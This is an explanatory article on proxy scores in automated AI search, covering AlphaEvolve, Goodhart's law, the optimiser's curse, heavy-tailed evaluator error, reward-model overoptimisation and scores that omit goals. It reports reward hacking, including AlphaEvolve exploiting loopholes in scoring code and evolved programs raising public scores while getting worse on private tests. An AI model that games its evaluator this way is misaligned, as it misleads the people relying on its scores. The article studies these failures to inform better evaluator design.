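# Proxy scores in automated AI search: how an easily optimised metric misdirects a search, and what distance-based scoring can fix

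## How an automated search uses a score

An automated search is a computer procedure that generates possible solutions to a problem, scores each one and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Researchers use these searches to look for faster programs, new molecules, mathematical constructions, proofs and better ways of training AI systems. A large language model now often generates the solutions. Each proposed solution is called a candidate, and the code or model that scores it is called the evaluator.

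The intended goal is what the designers want the search to achieve. A computer can seldom measure this directly, at least not thousands of times unsupervised, so the designers give the search a substitute number, the proxy score. The score and the goal agree well enough on most candidates. But a search that examines many candidates will tend to find some on which they disagree, and it will keep any of those that score well.

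### One turn of the loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves computer programs, is a convenient example because Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its loop in detail in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that can change, and an evaluation function that takes a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers being better.

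1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt out of these programs, the scores they received and some instructions.
3. A language model replies with an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator runs the resulting child program and scores it.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores, and later turns can draw on it.

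The scores therefore affect which programs become parents. They also appear in the model's prompt, for example as 79.6% accuracy for one version of an image classifier and 86.2% for another. A population of near-identical programs soon stops producing new ideas, so the database keeps more than just the top scorers. It borrows from methods that keep the best candidate of each of several kinds and that let separate populations develop side by side.

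No step of the search needs a person. According to *Quantify the optimization target* in Google Cloud's current user guide, AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if somebody has to judge each solution by hand. The user hosts and runs the evaluator, and AlphaEvolve proposes programs and receives their scores.

The method works well where a good evaluator exists. Novikov and colleagues applied it to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and found a better one in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years.

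*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind AlphaEvolve with a problem about graphs. The task is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible with edges, without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four edges. A conventional local search starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score rises. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that draws the graph, runs the program and scores the resulting graph. Each step takes far more computation because it needs a call to a language model. But the search can skip a vast number of mediocre graphs that no short program would produce, and a short program can produce the best answer, the 175-edge Hoffman–Singleton graph.

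Even in a problem as clean as this the score is a proxy. The mathematician wants a legal graph with many edges, and the search maximises something like

s(G) = e − λc,

where e is the number of edges in the graph G, c is the number of triangles and four-edge loops, and λ is the penalty for each of them. With λ = 1 the score and the goal agree. Deleting one edge from a forbidden loop costs one point and wins back at least one, so no illegal graph can beat the best legal one. With λ = 0.001 they come apart. The graph that joins every pair of points has 1,225 edges and 710,500 forbidden loops, which gives it a score of 514.5, nearly three times that of the Hoffman–Singleton graph.

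### Search mode

When scores are quick to compute, conventional methods can still do better than a language model, because they try millions of graphs in the time the model takes to write one program. Georgiev and colleagues therefore had AlphaEvolve write programs that are themselves search procedures, which they call search mode. The evaluator gives each program the best construction found so far as a starting point and a fixed time to run, say 100 seconds (Novikov and colleagues mention 1,000). The program's score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. One slow call to the model thus starts a fast search that may cover millions of constructions.

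Early in a run, the programs that survive are those that make large gains from a crude start. Later, they are the ones that make fine adjustments to something already good. Several specialised programs, run in sequence, often produce the final construction. The sequence may be hard to interpret, but its output is an ordinary mathematical object that anyone can examine.

Search mode also selects from far more candidates than the number of programs suggests. If a run evaluates 1,000 programs and each tries a million constructions, the winner is the highest-scoring of about a billion. These constructions are far from independent, since each program builds on what earlier ones found, but a rare construction that the evaluator scores too highly still has a great many chances to turn up.

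### When the score is the only feedback

Selection compares only scores, so it treats two candidates with the same score alike, whatever else differs between them. Suppose one program builds the 175-edge graph in five readable lines and another builds it from several hundred lines of tuned constants. An evaluator that counts edges gives both a score of 175, so the readable program is no more likely to become a parent.

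Novikov and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and give simplicity as an example of a quality that is hard to capture in an evaluation function. They use a separate language model to grade programs for simplicity. The system can then add the grade to the other scores or discard programs that fail. Either way, simplicity affects the search only after someone has turned it into a number or a test.

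Changing the score can change what kind of program the search produces. Georgiev and colleagues used search mode when they did not need the programs to be interpretable or general, and the resulting programs were not easy to interpret. When they wanted a construction that works at every size, they scored each program on its performance across a range of sizes. This was harder for the system, but one of the resulting constructions inspired a new paper by the mathematician Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors.

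What the generator proposes depends on its prompt as well as on the score. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry that satisfy a condition about lines. In a plane with q² points, where q is itself a square number, it found only sets of size q² − O(q log q). They then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a set of about q² − q^(3/2) points was possible, which is a much larger saving when q is large. On the next run, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets of size q² − cq^(3/2) for a small constant c, and it eventually reached the size given in the prompt. Such advice can improve the candidates, but the search still rejects a candidate that follows the advice and scores badly.

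Much of the human work therefore goes into the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that subject-matter experts spent many months of significant effort discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring schemes that best guided the system toward valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but the two findings are compatible because a first scoring function is quick to write, while finding out what it rewards takes repeated runs.

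Some goals can't be written as a formula. For these, Google Cloud suggests showing an expert pairs of outputs, recording which output the expert prefers in each pair, fitting a statistical model to those choices and using the model as the score. This makes an automated search possible, but the search then optimises a prediction of one person's preferences, which is a step further from the goal than the preferences themselves.

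### Best-of-n, evolution and agents

Automated searches differ in how much use they make of the score, and three arrangements cover most of the evidence on proxy scores. The simplest is best-of-n. The system draws n candidates x₁, …, xₙ independently and keeps the one with the highest score:

x* = the xᵢ with the largest s(xᵢ).

Best-of-n uses the score only once, at the end, so the score has no effect on what the generator produces. Selection pressure, or how strongly the search favours high scores, depends only on n, which makes best-of-n the easiest case to analyse mathematically.

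In evolutionary program search systems such as AlphaEvolve, the scores from one round influence which programs are proposed in the next. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 distinct programs. The winning program was a median of six steps from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks, and most of the effort went into branches that did not lead to the winner. Those branches still add to the selection pressure. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, argues that the number to track in an evolutionary loop is the total number of candidates evaluated, so spreading the same budget over more generations need not reduce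 the risk of picking a candidate that the evaluator scores too highly.

The third arrangement gives AI agents a research problem, a place to run experiments and a service that scores their results. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. To score an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the "performance gap recovered". This score is the fraction of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels that the idea closed. Anthropic removed the training and test labels from the workspaces and let the agents submit as often as they liked.

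In an evolutionary search, a program is kept or discarded based on its score, whereas an agent can read its score and plan around it. The agent can use the score to design its next experiment, choose which of several private runs to submit, or work out how the evaluator behaves.

### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

Each candidate x meets the intended goal to some degree g(x) and has a proxy score s(x). The designers want the candidate with the largest g, but the search never observes g and returns the candidate with the largest s it could find. Akhbari similarly distinguishes an evaluator from a "true quality" that nobody can compute in practice. Akhbari treats the distance between the two as a property of the whole system, because it depends on how hard the system searches as well as how good the evaluator is.

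Programming contests let us partly measure g, because they keep a private set of tests for the final judging. Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 cases in which a search had improved its public score and ran the successive best programs on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their public gains did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite raising its public score. Thirty cases are too few to say how common this is, but they do show that a program can get worse while its score rises.

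The usual name for the general problem is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting the money supply, which they could hope to control. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopaedia entry, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

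The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities. Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had put the idea in similar words a year earlier. Goodhart credits the sentence to her.

Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the difference in wording matters. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The statistical link that collapsed in the 1970s was between something the banks could steer and something they cared about. Goodhart was warning about targeting one thing in the hope of moving another, and his wording leaves room for scores that measure the goal itself.

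Goodhart's law has since been applied more widely. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, use the term for any case in which people use a metric to improve a system until further optimisation is useless or harmful, and they concede that the law's meaning may have become ambiguous. In Goodhart's setting, the link between a metric and its goal breaks largely because people change their behaviour once they have a target to meet. Candidate graphs have no behaviour to change, but the law extends to automated search because selecting among enough candidates can break the link on its own, by picking out the unusual cases in which a high score and a good result do not go together.

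Reward hacking, a narrower term, means raising the proxy score without a matching gain in the intended goal, by exploiting a fault in how the score is defined or computed. A search can do this without intent, because a candidate that exploits the fault scores well and survives.

### How a score can mislead

A search can finish with a high score and a poor candidate for several reasons, which call for different remedies. An evaluator that makes random errors will overrate some candidates, and choosing the highest score favours them. Other scores are accurate but omit part of the goal, so the search may sacrifice that part to raise the score. A score can also have the wrong shape if it can rise without limit, gives a worthless candidate the best possible value, or stays flat where the search needs guidance. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results with a continuous score than with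 a discrete one. A deceptive score has its best value in the right place, but the candidates on the way there score worse than those on the way to a dead end. The evaluator may also contain a fault that candidates can exploit, as Georgiev and colleagues found when AlphaEvolve used loopholes in some of their scoring code.

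## Why the winning candidate is worse than its score suggests

Random error is the simplest way for a score to mislead, and best-of-n is the simplest search in which to study it. Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error,

s = g + ε,

where g and ε are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. This evaluator is unbiased, since over all candidates it overrates as often as it underrates. But a search that keeps the highest score will mostly keep candidates that the evaluator has overrated.

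Quality and error follow the same distribution, so for any given score their expected values must be equal. They also add up to the score, which means that

E[g | s] = s/2.

A candidate that scores 4 therefore has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are luck. If the error has variance v instead of 1, a candidate that scores s has an expected quality of s/(1 + v).

Best-of-n selects by score alone, so the winner's expected quality is half its expected score. The scores have variance 2, and the highest of n scores averages √2 κₙ, where κₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (about 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand).

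| Candidates (n) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between score and quality widens as n grows, but quality keeps rising, so a longer search is still worth running with this kind of error, although only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. Improving the evaluator may be more efficient. At n = 1,000, cutting the error variance to a quarter raises the winner's quality from 2.29 to 2.90. With the original evaluator, the search would need nearly 30,000 candidates to reach 2.90.

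### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis, where projects are ranked by their estimated value. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project falls short of its estimate on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. If all the options are equally good, the winner leads only by luck, and its estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 2.04 with thirty. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods before comparing them, which means halving every score in the example with normal distributions.

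Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so when all scores are equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best choice and only the estimate of its quality is wrong. The choice can be wrong when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scores 2 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected qualities are 0.5 and 1.2, so the second is the better choice. If a search tests some candidates on a handful of cases and others on hundreds, comparing raw scores will tend to favour the least tested.

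Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in searches where a small language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, a program scored them on a fixed set of questions, and the best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 questions not used in the search. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final instructions' score during the search was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

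The same arithmetic applies within a round. If V is the variance of true accuracy among the rewrites and N is the variance of the noise that differs between them, the best-scoring rewrite's true lead over the round's average is V/(V + N) times its measured lead. With 16 questions, the true lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on the model and the task. An error that all four rewrites share, such as one from a lucky score for the current version, shifts their measured gains equally and doesn't affect which of them wins.

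Keeping only the changes that seem to help makes the bias worse when most changes do harm. In these runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. A change that truly lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages half a standard deviation, even though accuracy has fallen by a full standard deviation.

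Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in GEPA, a program that evolves instructions for language models. With 16 validation questions, GEPA measured a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task, where the real gain was 19.2. On school mathematics problems, it measured a gain of 6.2 points for instructions that were actually 0.9 points worse. A validation set of 256 questions removed most of the discrepancy but didn't lead GEPA to better instructions. In longer runs on the classification task, the real gain was between 18 and 21 points for every size of validation set, perhaps because GEPA could try ten times as many candidates on the same budget with the small set. The simpler search did find better instructions for that task with a larger selection set. Its real gain for the smaller of two models rose from about 14 to 24 points when the set grew from 16 questions to 256. How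 much noise harms the chosen instructions, and not just the estimate of their quality, therefore depends on how else the search could use its evaluation budget.

### A rare fault in the evaluator

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones almost never occur. Suppose the evaluator also has a fault that adds 100 points to the score of one candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality. Any candidate with the bonus outscores every candidate without it.

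| Candidates (n) | Chance that at least one has the bonus | Winner's quality, no fault | Winner's quality, with fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 2,500 | 92% | 2.47 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | 1.06 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 3.44 | 2.29 |

A small search rarely encounters the fault, so quality at first rises almost as it would without the fault. Quality peaks at about 1.6 near n = 140.

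The winner's average quality falls when a typical search contains one or two candidates with the bonus. At n = 1,000, 37% of searches contain none, and their winners have an average quality of 2.29. Another 37% contain exactly one. That candidate wins whatever its quality, so its average quality is 0, the same as a candidate picked at random. The remaining 26% contain two or more, and their winners average about 0.47. The average across all searches is 0.97, lower than for searches of ten candidates.

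Quality rises again once several candidates have the bonus, because the bonus is the same for each of them and the score again ranks them by quality plus ordinary noise. A search of 10,000 candidates contains about ten with the bonus, so it does about as well as best-of-10 without the fault. A search of a million does as well as a search of 1,000 would have done. In the long run, the fault means the search needs a thousand times as many candidates to reach the same quality, but it doesn't limit the quality the search can reach.

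A jump from 5 points to 100 would be easy to spot in the search's records, but a fault that adds only a small bonus is harder to notice.

### Heavy-tailed error

The recovery depends on every faulty candidate getting the same bonus. If the bonuses vary and have no upper limit, a larger search can find larger bonuses. The outcome then depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how fast the probability of a value above t falls as t grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, for example when it is proportional to t⁻³. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

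Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed a search that accepts any candidate scoring at least t, and then raised t. They proved that the expected quality of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of the whole population under these conditions:

- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it.
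- The tail of quality is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error: for some p > 1, tᵖ P(g > t)/P(ε > t) goes to zero.

In the limit, the search does no better than picking at random, although the score rises without end. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also proved that the expected quality of the accepted candidates grows without limit if quality has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the error is independent of quality and has a tail light enough that P(ε > t + 1)/P(ε > t) goes to zero. Normally distributed error has such a tail.

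The outcome depends on the relative tails of quality and error. A high score can come from high quality, a large error or some of each, and the search mostly finds the most likely combination. When both are normal, that is an even split, because two moderately unusual values are far more likely than one extraordinary value. Now suppose that quality is standard normal but the probability of an error above t is proportional to t⁻³. To score 100, a candidate of average quality needs an error of 100, while one of quality 2 needs an error of 98. The smaller error is only about 6% more likely, but just 2.3% of candidates have a quality of 2 or more. High quality therefore barely helps a candidate reach 100, and most of those that do are ordinary candidates with enormous errors. If quality had the heavier tail, most top scorers would be good.

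These theorems describe what happens in the limit, and a real search stops long before that. The rare fault meets every condition of the favourable theorem, since its bonus never exceeds 100 and the rest of the error is normally distributed. Quality therefore eventually grows without limit, but before that it drops from 1.6 to 0.6.

The winner can be worse on average than a random pick only if the errors favour bad candidates. When error is independent of quality, a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of scoring highly, so at worst the search does no better on average than a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They trace the difference to the tail of the discrepancy between measure and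 goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the dependence between goal and discrepancy also matters. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur in poor candidates, and optimisation drives quality down to zero.

Light-tailed error does not guarantee success when the error depends on quality, even if the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the score is exact, except that candidates with quality between −1 and 1 have normal error with variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from this mediocre group, so the winner's expected quality never gets far above 1. (They put the limit at 0, but it is 1, because the better candidates within the group are still more likely to score very highly.)

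Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors in two real evaluators. Both were reward models, which are language models trained to predict how much people will like an answer. Their scores looked approximately normal in most tests, including one on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but one model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme enough to cause the catastrophic case, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The scores are only indirect evidence about the errors.

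### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

The number of candidates measures selection pressure well for best-of-n, but comparing it with other methods needs a common scale. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected candidates, P, lies from the generator's original distribution, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means that selection has changed nothing.

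For best-of-n the calculation is short. Replace each score by its percentile u, between 0 and 1. Ordinary candidates are spread evenly over this range, while the winner of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over winners. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

D = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

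The formula is exact when no two candidates tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound, which can be far above the true value. For example, if a generator produces just two outputs, each half the time, selection can shift its output distribution by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of candidates increases.

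Divergence limits how much a search can gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normal with standard deviation σ, no selection method with divergence K can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). Best-of-1,000 has K = 5.91, so its limit is 3.44 when σ = 1. It gains 3.24 with a score that measures quality perfectly and 2.29 with the noisy score from the first example.

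Designers also use divergence as a safeguard because they expect an evaluator's errors to stay small on candidates that resemble the generator's ordinary output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that when the error is bounded, the average gap between score and quality can grow by at most M√(D/2), where D is the divergence and M is the width of the range of possible errors. This bound can be very loose. For the fault with the 100-point bonus, it allows the fault's average contribution to the score to grow by 84 points at n = 10, when the actual growth is 0.9.

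There is no such guarantee for heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, some distribution of candidates has an arbitrarily high average score and arbitrarily little divergence from the generator. Suppose an output occurs once in a billion draws and mistakenly receives a million points. Producing it once in 10,000 draws instead raises the average score by 100 and the divergence by about 0.001 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for best-of-2. A limit on divergence therefore cannot rule out such a distribution, although the theorem proves only that one exists, and a given search may never find it.

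### The overoptimisation experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of these effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers commonly train a chatbot to score well on a reward model, which stands in for human judges. Testing how well the result pleases people takes many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

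The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain and β describes the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

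By the best-of-n formula, a search that continues past its peak loses its gain slowly. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If a search peaks at 100 candidates, continuing to 10,000 would lose about a quarter of the gain. Losing all of it would take about five million candidates, far more than Gao and colleagues tested.

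Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the proxies were little better than chance. Of the models writing the answers, one with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two. A penalty on divergence worked only like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence.

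Normal error that is independent of quality can't explain the fall, because with such error the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may learn to reward length even where extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and quality are dependent, since the reward models they measured seemed to have light tails. These experiments don't test either explanation directly. The gold model is also a stand-in for people, so the experiments miss any difference between its scores and what people want.

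*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged quality, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score grew in line with √(log M) as the number of labelled training pairs, M, rose from 600 to 300,000. This fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though for the smallest proxy it was barely distinguishable from growth in proportion to log M. In their theoretical model, the useful amount of divergence grows like log M. For best-of-n, this means that the number of candidates worth comparing grows at most in proportion to the number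 of labels, and extra candidates beyond that mainly give the proxy more chances to be wrong.

### Shapes of the curve

Whether quality rises before it falls can depend on which output the evaluator overrates. Wahi gives a small example that can be worked out exactly. A generator has five possible outputs, and a faulty evaluator gives its highest score to a poor one that occurs once in 200 draws. The true reward is 0.31 for a single draw and reaches 0.68 at n = 8 draws, when the search usually finds a good output and seldom finds the overrated one. The reward falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as the search selects the overrated output more often. If the evaluator instead overrates the generator's most common output, which is worthless, the reward drops to 0.18 at n = 2 and keeps falling. Adding the same constant to every score would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the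 same.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible curves for true quality under best-of-n and related methods, which select among a model's answers without retraining it. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The shape depends on how true quality changes with the score at the two ends of the score's range.

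| At the lowest scores, quality | At the highest scores, quality | As selection gets stronger, quality |
|---|---|---|
| rises with the score | rises with the score | rises throughout |
| rises | falls | rises, then falls |
| falls | rises | falls, then rises |
| falls | falls | falls throughout |

In the second case, the peak can lie below n = 1, so every actual search is already past it. Wahi's overrated common output is an example.

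The best-of-n curve turns no more often than expected quality does as the score rises. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded measure of quality is too strong. The rare-fault curve turns twice, near n = 140 and again near n = 2,500, and capping quality at plus or minus 10 to make it bounded changes none of the figures in the table. With the rare fault, expected quality rises with the score among ordinary candidates, drops at the first candidates with the bonus and then rises again. The four shapes therefore cover cases where expected quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

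In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and altered the proxy so that, among the highest-scoring answers only, a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when this affected just the top 5%, a softer rule that chooses at random but favours high scores gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. They also trained small proxies on the preferences of a larger reward model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger. Where a proxy was at odds with true quality from the start, the best policy was not to select at all.

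The proxy score rises in all of these cases, so it can't show where quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method for finding the peak, but it needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

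## What a score leaves out, and when maximising it is safe

A score can be free of random error and still lead a search to a bad result, because it leaves out something the designers want. Suppose a search divides a budget of 100 between two uses, spending a on one and b on the other. The intended goal is

g = ln a + ln b,

but the score is only s = ln a. The best division is 50 for each use, where the goal is 7.82. The search starts with 10 on each and 80 unspent.

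| a | b | Score | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.91 | 6.21 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |
| towards 100 | towards 0 | towards 4.61 | towards −∞ |

The score and the goal rise together while there is unspent money. Once a reaches 90, every unit added to a comes out of b. Raising a from 90 to 99 adds only 0.10 to the score but lowers the goal to slightly below its starting value. As b approaches zero, the goal falls without limit while the score still rises a little at every step.

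Measuring a more precisely would not help, because the score already measures it exactly, but giving b even a small weight would help a great deal. With the score ln a + 0.1 ln b, the search settles at about a = 91 and b = 9, where the goal's value is 6.72. Counting b at a tenth of its proper weight therefore lowers the goal by 1.1 points, whereas leaving b out can lower it without limit.

### When an omission is costly

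Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model the designers care about L attributes of the world, and the score depends on only some of them. The model rests on these assumptions:

- The goal rises continuously with every attribute, and the score rises continuously with every attribute it includes.
- Attributes compete for resources. A continuous constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the room it leaves.
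- The optimiser pushes the score all the way to its highest possible value, or upwards forever if there is no highest value.

If the optimiser settles in one state, every attribute the score omits must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could lower one that wasn't a little further and use the freed resources to raise the score.

An attribute can reach its minimum without disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when the goal is certain to end up below any given level. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, this happens for every incomplete score if and only if, for every u, the possible states with a goal of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The budget example meets this condition if the attributes are ln a and ln b, which have no lower limit.

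Small changes to the goal in the example remove the catastrophe. If the goal were a + b, moving money from b to a would not change the total, and maximising a alone would reach the best possible value of 100. If the goal were √a + √b, spending nothing on b would lower it from 14.1 to 10, a limited loss. Whether an omission is ruinous therefore depends on how far the goal falls when the omitted quality reaches its lowest value.

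Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. When the score includes only revenue and engagement quality, overall value rises at first and then falls. If the score is the sum of those two, the search ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or community well-being. The overall value is then 14.1, when 20 was possible.

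They also examine two remedies. The first is to make the optimiser leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that every gain in a suitably chosen score is a gain in the goal. In the budget example, fixing b at 10 would stop the search at a = 90, which is short of the best division but well above the start. This is hard to do when nobody has a full list of what the score omits. The second is to revise the score as the search proceeds, so that it always includes the attributes that currently give the most benefit per unit of resources. At a = 90, an extra unit of b is worth nine times as much as an extra unit of a, so a score that can include only one of them should already have switched to b. Revising the score guarantees improvement only over small steps and with an optimiser that doesn't waste resources.

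An incomplete score can also be useful when the optimiser is limited. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on the status quo, however little information designers can supply about the true reward. In the same model, a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information.

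### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Omission is one of several reasons a score can diverge from its goal under optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when picking the highest score selects for lucky errors as well as real quality. For example, a search that times each program once and keeps the fastest may keep one that just had a lucky run. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes this variant of Goodhart's law as apparently the easiest to overcome, using a Bayesian correction.

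Extremal Goodhart occurs when a search reaches candidates for which the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Suppose a search for drugs uses a model fitted to small molecules, and the larger of these bind better. The search may propose molecules ten times larger than any in the data, even though the trend doesn't continue to that size. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures either to a model that was too simple, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve, or to a relationship that changes beyond some point. In the budget example, the relationship changes at a = 90, where the unspent money runs out.

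Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated but raising the score directly does not help achieve the goal. Among programs written by people, well-commented ones may have fewer bugs, because careful programmers tend to both write comments and avoid bugs. Picking the best-commented program from an existing collection would then favour programs with fewer bugs. But an evolutionary search that rewards comments can add them without fixing any bugs.

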